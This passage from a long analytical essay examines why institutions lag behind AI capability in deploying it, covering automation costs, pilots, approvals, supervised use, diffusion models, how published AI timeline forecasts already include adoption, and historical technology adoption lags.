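A reliable system must still cost less than the people who do the work now. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how often this is true of computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 414 tasks in American businesses that the software could do, asked people who knew the jobs how accurate it would have to be, and calculated the cost of building, running and maintaining a system that good. Only 23% of the wages paid for these tasks went to work that would be cheaper to automate.

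Their example of a failure is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of the system. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

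Some of this delay comes from waiting for prices to fall. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that computing gets 22% cheaper each year. If the whole cost of a system fell at that rate, one that was ten times too expensive would take about nine years to become worthwhile. Engineers' time may not get cheaper that fast, unless AI does more of the engineering.

Selling one system to many firms can close the gap much sooner. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to firms that automate only part of a task. Raising accuracy from good to near-perfect is disproportionately expensive, so a firm may do best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. If each firm builds its own system, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks, and full automation for only 2.4%.

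Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often permanent. If they're right, many institutions would never have a financial reason to let AI work alone. But the conclusion depends on who pays for development. In their model, if one system serves the whole economy, automation is worthwhile for work that accounts for 99.6% of the pay, and full automation for 95.8%. Firms that rent a general model from an AI company are probably closer to this shared case, although they still have to pay for integration. An institution could therefore fail the cost stage for years, then pass as soon as a vendor offers the system as a service.

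In the pilot, a business unit tries the system on a limited amount of real work. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they often start with their own employees, because mistakes there do less damage and coworkers can catch them. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, argues that a pilot needs a rule, set in advance, for which results will lead to deployment and which will end the project. Without one, the pilot can continue as a recurring cost.

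### Reviews, permission and liability

Security staff ask what the system can access. Costa cites a finding that most corporate connections to generative AI lack single sign-on, the shared login a company uses to control who sees what. An assistant that ignores those controls could show a junior employee the payroll. Reviewers also worry about confidential data leaving the company, and about prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page take control of the model.

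In a hospital, one committee may handle several stages. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) recommends a governance committee that first asks whether the clinical need is clear, then checks each tool's regulatory approval, security and fit with other systems. A hospital that follows this advice needs legal permission before it can finish procurement.

Legal permission doesn't always establish that a system works. *Beyond Benchmarks* notes that most AI imaging software in the United States reaches the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to an existing device, but does not have to run a prospective clinical trial. This shortens the legal stage but leaves each hospital with more to check.

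Even without a product regulator, getting permission can take longer than building the system. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), who work at an AI research centre in the Philippine education department, describe a system that estimates young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs to help public schools find children who may need a referral. The team had an early model within two months, after visiting one school. Collecting data at more schools took over six further months, because the team had to negotiate access to each one and could work only at certain points in the school year. When the paper was written, about a dozen schools had used the system, which was still somewhere between internal validation and a limited pilot.

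Two months of building and six or more of negotiation would give a multiplier of at least four. But Legara and colleagues report that the team held the system back because its training data covered too narrow a range of schools. A model built after one school visit had probably not reached its capability date, so the technical timeline should include much of the six months.

The second project analyses recordings of children reading aloud, to find early signs of learning difficulties. The team had already dropped an earlier plan because the data it needed weren't available. Before any wider use, internal reviewers wanted:

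- limits on who could see a child's risk score;
- a comparison with existing screening methods;
- safeguards against stigmatising labels;
- a route for referring children to qualified staff;
- rules on consent and on how long to keep the data;
- monitoring, and a plan for continuity when the leadership changes.

A better model would meet few of these demands. But these are two projects described by people close to them, so they can't show how common such delays are.

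Liability is harder to settle for autonomous use. A supervisor who signs each decision takes some responsibility for it. If nobody signs, the institution, the vendor or an insurer has to accept that risk. Costa points out that a system can work and still be unfit for production because nobody can answer for what it does. Payment rules can also block a project. If a health insurer pays only for scans that a doctor has read, a clinic that stops using doctors to read them loses that income. Legara and colleagues add that a system can do well in a pilot and still be shut down when the project's funding ends, because nobody has budgeted for maintenance and retraining.

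### From checked work to unchecked work

Supervised use often begins with a period when the system has no influence on the work. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes this for the model CathEF. A software platform shared by six hospitals brought CathEF into the catheterisation laboratory, where doctors examine the heart through thin tubes. The model first ran in silent mode, processing scans without clinicians using the results. Next, clinicians saw its output, and then they used it under monitoring. The platform logs whether they agree with each result, and a hospital would later need this evidence to remove the checks.

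Legara and colleagues warn that supervision becomes a formality where qualified reviewers are scarce. The institution then collects a long record of approvals that gives little evidence of how often the system was right.

*ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI systems that coordinate hospital care, describes how a hospital could decide to stop requiring human approval for a system's actions. The hospital replays its own past cases with deliberate faults added, and measures how many faults the safeguards catch and how often they block something harmless. A local committee then reviews the system's decisions and the cases it referred to people, and lets it carry out actions only if the results meet criteria set in advance. The framework's evaluation involved no patients or real clinical decisions, so it does not show how long a committee would take or how often it would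 approve a system.

Part of the wait comes from the number of cases needed to show that a system is reliable. If a system makes no serious errors in n independent cases, the institution can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error. An office that settles 20 claims a day reaches that number in 150 working days, but one that settles 20 a month needs twelve and a half years. A single serious error raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases. For some work, no trial could be long enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Engineers have to show that a design meets this target by analysing possible failures instead of waiting for them to happen.

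Frequent model upgrades make this worse. Pan and colleagues found that a new model can break an agent that worked with the old one, and that some teams keep old models running for this reason. If an institution needs a year to collect enough cases and changes models every six months, it will never finish unless the committee accepts the old model's record as evidence about the new one.

### Turning stages into years

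If an attempt at a stage takes t years and succeeds with probability p, and the institution tries again after each failure, it will need 1/p attempts on average. The expected time for the stage is therefore t/p. Three of the stages are enough for an example:

| Stage | Years per attempt (t) | Pass rate (p) | Expected years (t/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Approval | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
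| Supervised use | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The total is six years. With the capability four years away, the multiplier is 2.5, as in the insurance example. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find.

The pilot takes the least time per attempt, but it accounts for as much of the lag as the other stages because it fails so often. Raising its pass rate from 25% to 50% would save a year, as would halving the length of each attempt.

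The average is six years and the median is five and a half. One institution in 16 would pass every stage on the first attempt and finish in two and a half years, while about 11% would need more than nine years.

The formula assumes that the odds of success stay the same after a failure, although an institution that learns from a failed pilot should do better the next time. It also assumes that every institution keeps trying until it succeeds, but in practice many give up and so have no use date to forecast. A pass rate from a funnel like Costa's, where projects drop out, therefore measures something different from the p in t/p, which applies only to institutions that keep trying.

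### Overlaps, early starts and setbacks

Adding up the stages is correct only if each one starts when the last one ends. Suppose the institution runs the pilot while the regulator considers approval, and each takes two years on average. If the durations follow an exponential distribution, the expected time remaining is the same however long the work has already taken. The first to finish takes one year on average, and the other then has an expected two years left, so together they take an average of three years instead of four. This reduces the lag to five years and the multiplier to 2.25. If both always took exactly two years, they would take two years together and the multiplier would be 2.

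An institution can also start before the capability date. If it begins two years early and still goes through the stages one at a time, the lag after that date is four years and the multiplier is 2. This is only partly realistic, because no one can build a record of supervised use for a system that doesn't exist yet. But an institution can use an older, weaker system to find out whether it may lawfully use its data, which exceptions need human judgement and how to measure quality. Tewari argues that this kind of learning stays useful when the model changes.

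Delays can also compound. In the example, a failure means repeating one stage. If a refusal at any stage sent the project back to a new pilot, for instance because the regulator's objections required a redesign, the expected lag would be 14 years. Only one attempt in 16 would pass every stage, and the average attempt would take 0.875 years, since most would fail in the pilot.

| How the same three stages fit together | Expected lag | Multiplier if capability is 4 years away |
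|---|---|---|
| One after another | 6 years | 2.5 |
| Pilot and approval in parallel | 5 years | 2.25 |
| One after another, starting 2 years early | 4 years | 2 |
| Pilot and approval in parallel, starting 2 years early | 3 years | 1.75 |
| Any failure sends the project back to the pilot | 14 years | 4.5 |

Counting the stages therefore isn't enough to set the multiplier. A forecaster also needs to know how long each stage takes, how often attempts fail, which stages can overlap and what happens after a failure. The calculation doesn't lengthen the stages when the technology takes longer to build, so their total duration behaves like a fixed lag.

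### Reasons to wait

An institution may choose to start late. Tewari uses a real-options model, which treats the chance to invest later as valuable in itself. In the model, a firm can deploy AI now, which costs a lump sum and earns money at once but ties the firm to a system that captures only part of later improvements. It can wait to see how good AI becomes, then deploy only if that is profitable. Or it can pay for a pilot, which earns nothing directly but makes a later deployment more profitable.

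In Tewari's numerical illustration, the quality of today's AI is 1 and a firm that deploys now captures a fifth of any later improvement. The table shows what each choice is worth under two expectations about future quality:

| Expected future quality | Deploy now | Wait | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −0.098 | 0.014 | 0.117 |
| 2.4 | 0.016 | 0.160 | 0.726 |

Faster progress makes every option more valuable, but it raises the value of waiting more than that of deploying, and the value of a pilot most. Tewari calls this the AI waiting paradox. The result depends on how easily the firm can upgrade. If a firm that deployed could capture 80% of later improvement, deploying would be worth 0.358 even at the slower pace, more than either waiting or a pilot. Greater uncertainty also favours waiting and pilots, because a firm that hasn't committed can decide not to go ahead if progress disappoints.

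This is a problem for a constant multiplier, which gives a short lag whenever the technical timeline is short. A short timeline usually means AI is improving quickly, which in this model can give firms a reason to wait.

The argument is weaker for firms with strong competitors, since an insurer can't wait long if a rival settles claims in minutes. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm that invests in AI, includes competition only as a simple cost of delay. A firm that rents its AI model and can replace it with a better one at little cost also has much less reason to wait. Tewari's figures are illustrative. Because the economic model has only two dates, it can't show whether a firm would keep postponing year after year.

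### From the first institution to most of them

The first institution to finish can take much less time than the six-year average. Suppose 100 insurers start the three stages together and their results are independent. There is then a 99.8% chance that at least one passes every stage at the first attempt, which takes two and a half years. The multiplier is about 1.6 for the first insurer and 2.5 for the average one. The results wouldn't really be independent, because a regulator that refuses one insurer will probably refuse others for the same reason.

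Institutions also start at different times. Forecasters often describe diffusion with a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

share of institutions using the system = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the share that will eventually adopt, t₀ is the date when half of those have adopted, and r is the growth rate when almost nobody has. The climb from 10% to 90% of K takes 2 × ln 9/r, or 4.39/r years, and half of that time falls before t₀ and half after. That is 2.2 years if r is 2 and 8.8 years if r is 0.5.

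Going from 1% to 50% takes slightly longer, 4.6/r years. If 1% of the insurers that will ever adopt the system have done so by December 2036, half of them will have it 2.3 years later at the higher growth rate and 9.2 years later at the lower one. Counting from December 2026, the multiplier for half of adopters is 3.1 or 4.8. A forecaster who quotes a multiplier needs to say what share of eventual adopters it covers.

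The growth rate depends partly on how much of the work later institutions can skip. They can share a regulator's approval, but under *ClinGuard*'s proposal each new hospital would replay past cases and repeat the committee review with its own data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise, computing infrastructure and money to integrate AI. An adoption curve fitted to large companies could therefore be much too steep for the whole economy.

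Some economic models multiply AI capability by adoption directly. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) multiplies the share of tasks that AI could do by the share of those that firms have automated. If AI could do 60% of tasks and firms had automated 40% of those, AI would be doing 24% of all tasks. The result is a share of tasks, so it gives a date only after the modeller chooses how fast adoption grows. Chen uses a logistic curve with a growth rate of 2 per year and a ceiling of 80%, so adoption goes from a tenth to nine-tenths of its ceiling in 2.2 years. Chen justifies this speed only in general terms, by the cost of integrating and checking AI, and presents the model as a stress test of the economy, not a forecast.

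In *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, Song (2026) assumes that each year firms close a fraction of the gap between what AI could do and what it is doing. The fraction is close to zero while AI costs much more than wages, and rises towards 24% as AI becomes cheaper. In Song's illustration, AI could do 99% of tasks 39.7 years after an arbitrary starting date and does 99% after 49.0 years, a lag of 9.3 years and a ratio of 1.23.

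By the time AI could do 99% of tasks in that illustration, it was already doing 88% of them. Most adoption overlapped with the growth of ability, and the 9.3 years were spent adopting AI for the remaining tasks. Song and Chen each use a single speed for all the reviews, pilots and negotiations rather than counting stages, so their models can't show how much time an institution would save by dropping one of them.

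## What published forecasts already include

A deployment-lag multiplier is valid only for a forecast that excludes deployment time. Suppose an insurer reads a forecast that AI will settle claims without a clerk's approval in December 2036. The insurer mistakes this for the date when AI will first be able to do this, multiplies the ten years from December 2026 by 2.5, and arrives at December 2051. But the original forecast already included six years for pilots, approval and supervised use, so the insurer has counted deployment time twice.

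Partial double counting is harder to spot. In the three-stage example, the institution completes its pilot and approval four years after the capability date and begins supervised use in December 2034. If a published forecast gives that date, only the two years of supervised use remain, and adding them gives December 2036. Multiplying the eight years until the forecast date by 2.5 instead gives 2046.

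Deployment can enter a forecast through the definition of the milestone or the data the forecaster extrapolates. Survey respondents may also consider adoption even when researchers have told them to ignore it.

### Two questions in the 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median date was 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and the median date was 2116. Counted from 2023, the second date is 3.9 times as far away as the first.

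The wording of the questions contradicts Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that the later date includes deployment, which would have made 3.9 a ready-made timeline multiplier. Both definitions contained the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and an occupation counted as fully automatable once people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply, even if no employer bought one.

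Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. The gap between the dates shrank from 104 years to 69, but the wait for occupations went only from 3.7 to 3.9 times the wait for tasks, as a multiplier would predict. However, the question format can stretch answers in the same way. Half of the respondents gave the chance that a milestone would arrive by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which it would have certain chances of arriving. The 50% date for the tasks milestone was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second.

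Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ. They told only the tasks group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They asked the occupations group to think first about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then about a job likely to be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem more remote. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations. Others may have ignored the instruction to disregard adoption, which would put some deployment lag into the 2116 date, but we can't tell from the survey how many did.

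The 3.9 figure is also not any single respondent's estimate of a lag. Some participants answered about tasks and others about occupations, according to *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI*, a forum summary of the results. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the survey's median for AGI as 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Attributing the two dates to different definitions is fairer than calling one a capability date and the other a use date.

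A forecaster could add a deployment lag to the 2047 forecast, since the question left adoption out. But the forecast is for machines that are already cheaper than human workers, so the lag shouldn't include years spent waiting for prices to fall.

### What would happen without the people

Ajeya Cotra wrote in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple their median forecast.

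Cotra's own definitions depend on what would happen if all the people in a line of work stopped. In farming, output would fall by 100%, because tractors and harvesters can't run a farm by themselves. Cotra describes three milestones beyond that:

- Adequacy: machines can just barely keep producing without people, so removing the people costs less than 100% of output.
- Parity: removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people would.
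- Supremacy: removing the people would raise output. Chess is already like this, because a human partner no longer helps a computer.

Cotra defines six milestones by applying these three levels to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chips, factories and power plants that AI needs. Cotra's earlier definition of fully automated AI research, in which a company could fire its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed, falls somewhere between parity and supremacy.

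The post gives only rough dates. Cotra thought AI research might already have reached adequacy, and otherwise expected it within a couple of years, with parity a couple of years later and supremacy within a year after that. If each "couple" means two years, adequacy is two years away and supremacy five, a ratio of 2.5. That matches the multiplier in the insurance example, but here the three extra years are for AI to get better at research, not for institutions to catch up.

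Cotra also points out that nobody would bother to hand research over to AI as soon as it is barely adequate. This resembles a deployment lag, but a company would be right to wait, because the AI would be far worse than its staff. If the capability date is when AI matches those staff, it would not have arrived yet.

Parity already includes some use of AI. Losing the AI can hurt more than losing the people only if the people have come to rely on it, so anyone who forecasts when parity will arrive has to estimate how quickly they will. The production milestones include much more use. Cotra thinks that after AI research reaches supremacy, the rest would mainly be a matter of putting AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to operate. That is diffusion, so multiplying the date to allow for diffusion would count it twice.

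### The preferences of one company

The Automated Coder milestone is close to parity for software engineering, because the AI Futures Project defines it as the point where the leading AI company would sooner give up its engineers than its coding AI. The company would probably do better with both than with either alone, so it could reach the milestone with every engineer still employed and a person approving every change.

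The definition of the Automated Coder requires one company to depend on AI more than on its engineers. That company has already finished its pilots and security reviews, helped by willing staff and a system it built itself. A date for the Automated Coder therefore includes one company's deployment lag. This lag is probably among the shortest anywhere, since AI research needs no outside adopters. At that date, an insurer's software department would still have most of its own lag ahead.

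The forecasting method can bring in more adoption. The AI Futures Project first extrapolated time horizons, which come from tests. In August 2026 it added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were:

- an uplift of 2 at the time of the forecast;
- an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder;
- a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one.

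Going from 1 to 19 takes log2(19), or about 4.2 doublings. That is 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The estimate of 2 is uncertain. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, who may well overestimate, reported an average of 4. With the other numbers unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

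Engineers get uplift only by using AI tools, so the uplift trend already reflects how fast they learn to work with AI and how freely their employers let them. Another method extrapolates revenue, which depends on customers deciding to pay. The AI Futures Project was somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. But each author combined the methods into a single forecast, so a reader can't tell how much of the date depends on AI ability and how much on adoption.

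In August, the median forecasts for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The November update by Lifland and colleagues focuses on a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027, so Halstead's and Lifland's August medians for the Automated Coder look out of date.

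Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This is evidence about AI use as well as ability, because AI can speed up a company's progress this much only if its staff use it.

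Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That forecast is about ability, so a hospital or insurer can add its own full deployment lag to it.

### Erdil's revenue extrapolation

Revenue is central to Erdil's longer forecast for the full automation of remote work in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). American workers receive about 60% of the country's output as pay, and 46% of wages go to jobs that people can do from home, so those jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the same share worldwide would be about $30 trillion. Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

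The next step was to estimate when the revenue of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, would reach $20 trillion if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. The answer was seven to eight years. Buyers spent about $100 billion on NVIDIA's chips in 2024, and reaching $20 trillion from there takes between seven and eight doublings, or about one a year.

Erdil didn't expect that to last. Since early 2023, NVIDIA's revenue had grown by roughly the same dollar amount each quarter, and at that pace the threshold would be centuries away. Erdil thought this too pessimistic and assumed something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% with each doubling. After six doublings, growth is down to about an eighth of its starting rate. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was about 20 years, with around a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

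Most of Erdil's reasons for a longer timeline concern technology and investment, so the ratio of 2.5 to 2.9 (twenty years divided by seven or eight) is not simply a deployment multiplier. The revenue of internet companies, for example, doubled every year in the 1990s, and then its growth slowed tenfold. AI research needs computing power for experiments and data from the real world, so AI researchers alone might not speed it up much. Erdil also expected AI to lose much of its advantage in speed and cost on tasks that evolution has made people good at (Moravec's paradox). Computers may be billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but AI agents were less than ten times faster at the research tasks they did in 2025.

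Erdil assumed that automating all remote work would at first take at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now. If current price trends continue, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the estimated computing power of all human brains. Institutions matter to this argument mostly because slow adoption by customers slows revenue growth.

The $20 trillion threshold also means that Erdil's 20-year forecast already includes adoption. Businesses can't spend as much on AI as they now pay remote workers until they use it very widely, so multiplying the 20 years to allow for deployment counts adoption twice. The threshold may even be too high. If AI did the work for a tenth of the wages, revenue would need to reach only $2 trillion, which would happen more than three years sooner if revenue doubled every year.

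*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reported that by November 2026 Erdil was at Google DeepMind and had a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil's medians were about 2063 in the 2023 dialogue and about 2045 in 2025, though for slightly different milestones. "Full automation" could mean that machines can do all the work or that they are doing it, so readers need to know which Erdil meant before applying a deployment-lag multiplier to the 2040 forecast.

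Kokotajlo, Patel's other guest, disagreed with Erdil mostly about whether AI could improve itself many times over with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. In 2025 Erdil had given a similar event about a 10% chance within a decade. Changing their views on how fast hospitals or insurers adopt software would not settle the disagreement.

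### A panel's date for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026. The panel, which included AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events), forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. To qualify as AGI, a system must be commercially available and must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

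These dates include a little deployment. A developer has to put the system on sale, and the panel then has to agree that it qualifies, which could take years. But no customer has to use it, and a firm may have no reason to buy a system that costs five times as much as its staff. If the cost halved every year, it would match their pay in a little over two years.

The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, experts gave a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100 moves the date for a 50% chance to the late 2050s, if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

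On average, the panel's experts gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI would matter to society at least as much as electricity. They presumably expect weaker systems, many of them supervised, to have large effects before AGI, which they forecast for 2050. A multiplier of 2.5, counted from 2026, would move the 2050 date to 2086. Autonomous use of AGI could come well after 2050, but a forecaster can't multiply the time to AGI to estimate when AI will start to matter.

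### Where past forecasts went wrong

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a member of the same panel. The first three rows below concern ability, and the others concern use or its effects.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
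| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
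| Effects on GDP and employment | Not yet large (most forecasters) | Not yet large |

Forecasters underestimated both ability and use, but their errors about ability were much larger. Todd had expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it got there more than three years early. With a multiplier of 2.5, the matching level of use should then have been expected around eight years earlier, but the revenue forecast was wrong by months. The comparison is rough, because FrontierMath isn't a job and most of the use was supervised. The GDP forecast was also easy to get right, since almost any theory of deployment lag predicts little effect within 18 months.

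The largest errors were about mathematics. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd cites a December 2024 survey with a median of about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one of the problems the month before. The 2023 question was about feasibility, so slow institutions did not contribute to the error.

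Some forecasters did much better. In another survey, described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The same group expected AI to score 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, but it reached 72.6%. They also underestimated its score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. Those forecasts looked only about a year ahead, which may explain much of the difference.

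AI company leaders were the main group that predicted events too early. Todd found that events they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. The resulting multiplier of one to three, like the correction for the planning fallacy, adjusts for optimism and not specifically for deployment lag.

A forecaster who learns from these errors should probably bring capability dates forward and change use dates much less, which makes the lag between them longer. Whether to add that lag to a published date depends on what the date already covers:

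| Forecast | What it dates | Can a forecaster add a lag? |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: 2047 for every task | Machines could do the work better and more cheaply | Yes, except for time spent waiting for prices to fall |
| Grace and colleagues: 2116 for every occupation | Nearly the same ability, in a different question | Unclear, because some respondents may have included adoption |
| Cotra in Planned Obsolescence: AI research adequacy within a couple of years | AI could barely continue research without people | No, because the system is not yet good enough for anyone to hand work over |
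| Cotra in Planned Obsolescence: AI research parity and supremacy, up to about five years away | AI matters more than people to AI research, then does better without them | Yes for other industries |
| Cotra in Planned Obsolescence: AI production milestones, after research supremacy | AI and robots run the industries that produce AI | No for those industries, because the dates include building and installing the machines |
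| AI Futures Project: Automated Coder, August medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | One leading company would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI | Yes for other companies |
| Lifland and colleagues: Superhuman AI Researcher, likely in 2027 | One company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones | Yes for other companies |
| Lifland and colleagues: 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028 | Ability at virtually all tasks | Yes, in full |
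| Erdil: about 2045 for remote work | AI revenue as large as remote workers' pay | No |
| Patel, reporting Erdil: 2040 for full automation | Either ability or use | Only if it means ability |
| Forecasting Research Institute: 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) | A system is on sale and most of the panel agrees that it is AGI | Yes, for customers' adoption and any remaining fall in cost |

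## What older technologies suggest

Barnett's point that most technologies take decades to have widespread effects supports a lag, but it supports a multiplier only if technologies that take longer to develop also tend to take longer to adopt. Economists have much better records of adoption than of development, so most of the evidence bears on that relationship only indirectly.

### The lag after invention

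*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated how long countries took to start using 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, using data on 166 countries from 1820 to 2003. The adoption lag is the time from a technology's invention to its first adoption in a given country.

Comin and Hobijn inferred the date of first adoption from how use grew afterwards. In their model, a technology arrives as a stream of improved versions. Early versions add more to the range than later ones, so use grows quickly and then slows. If use is still climbing steeply in one country when it has levelled off in another of similar income, the first country probably started later. They fitted the curve to American data, then kept its general shape and estimated a starting date for every other country. Their estimates for steam and motor ships were 1813 for the United States,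 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Comin and Hobijn's published version (2010) gives an average of 45 years. Differences between technologies explained about three times as much of the variation as differences between countries.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag, all countries | Lag in the United States |
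|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 years | 25 years |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 years | 57 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 years | 20 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 years | 15 years |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 34 years | 26 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 8 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 years | 5 years |

These estimates are rough. The railway figure implies that Americans adopted passenger trains in about 1882, although they had been riding them for half a century by then. The study also measures lags from invention, so it leaves out the development time to which a multiplier would apply.

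It does show that lags have been shorter for newer technologies, by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later they were invented. If that held for AI, reaching a capability ten years later would delay its use by only 5.7 years, whereas a multiplier of 2.5 would delay it by 25 years.

Part of the trend is an artifact of the data, which end in 2003. Comin and Hobijn needed more than ten years of figures for each country, so countries that took up the internet in the late 1990s were left out. But the trend was almost as steep for technologies invented before 1950, which had much longer to spread, so it is probably real. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that it can't continue in a straight line. If it did, the lag would fall from eight years for the internet to zero for anything invented after about 2002.

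*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. It estimated that the lag falls by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology is invented, so the lag never reaches zero. If a technology with a six-year lag, like the internet in their estimates, were invented ten years later, its lag would be only about seven months shorter. Over the few decades that most AI forecasts cover, the lag would be almost fixed.

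The lag varies widely between technologies. Fink and colleagues estimate two years for 4G mobile networks, 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power. Some of the difference comes from the starting dates they use. They count 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, but electric cars from a 1973 prototype and solar power from a cell that Bell Labs made in 1954. Their 4G figures also count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it.

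How soon a technology reaches a country is also a weak guide to how widely it is used there. Comin and Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them.

### Products that were slow to sell

The nearest thing to a direct test is a study of household products, *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999). It covers 32 products sold in the United States, including dishwashers, televisions and calculators. Their "incubation time", from the last patent before launch to the first year of substantial sales, averaged 8.3 years. For the 28 products whose sales had peaked, the peak came an average of 19.6 years after launch.

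The correlation between the two periods was 0.68, so products that were slow to reach the market also tended to be slow to spread. A straight line through the 28 products gives:

years from launch to peak sales = 10.8 + 1.2 × incubation time

A product with a two-year incubation would take about 13 years to reach peak sales, and one with a twelve-year incubation about 25. The second incubation is six times as long, but the wait is less than twice as long, so even here a large part of the lag is fixed. The correlation also depends heavily on the dishwasher, which has the longest times in the sample, and falls to 0.54 without it.

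Incubation begins when development has essentially finished, which weakens the case for the multiplier. Kohli and colleagues expected the correlation because the same obstacles, such as complexity, hold back both early and later sales. The finding would help predict how quickly a finished AI system will spread after hospitals have struggled with it for five years, but not how long the lag will be for a system that doesn't exist yet.

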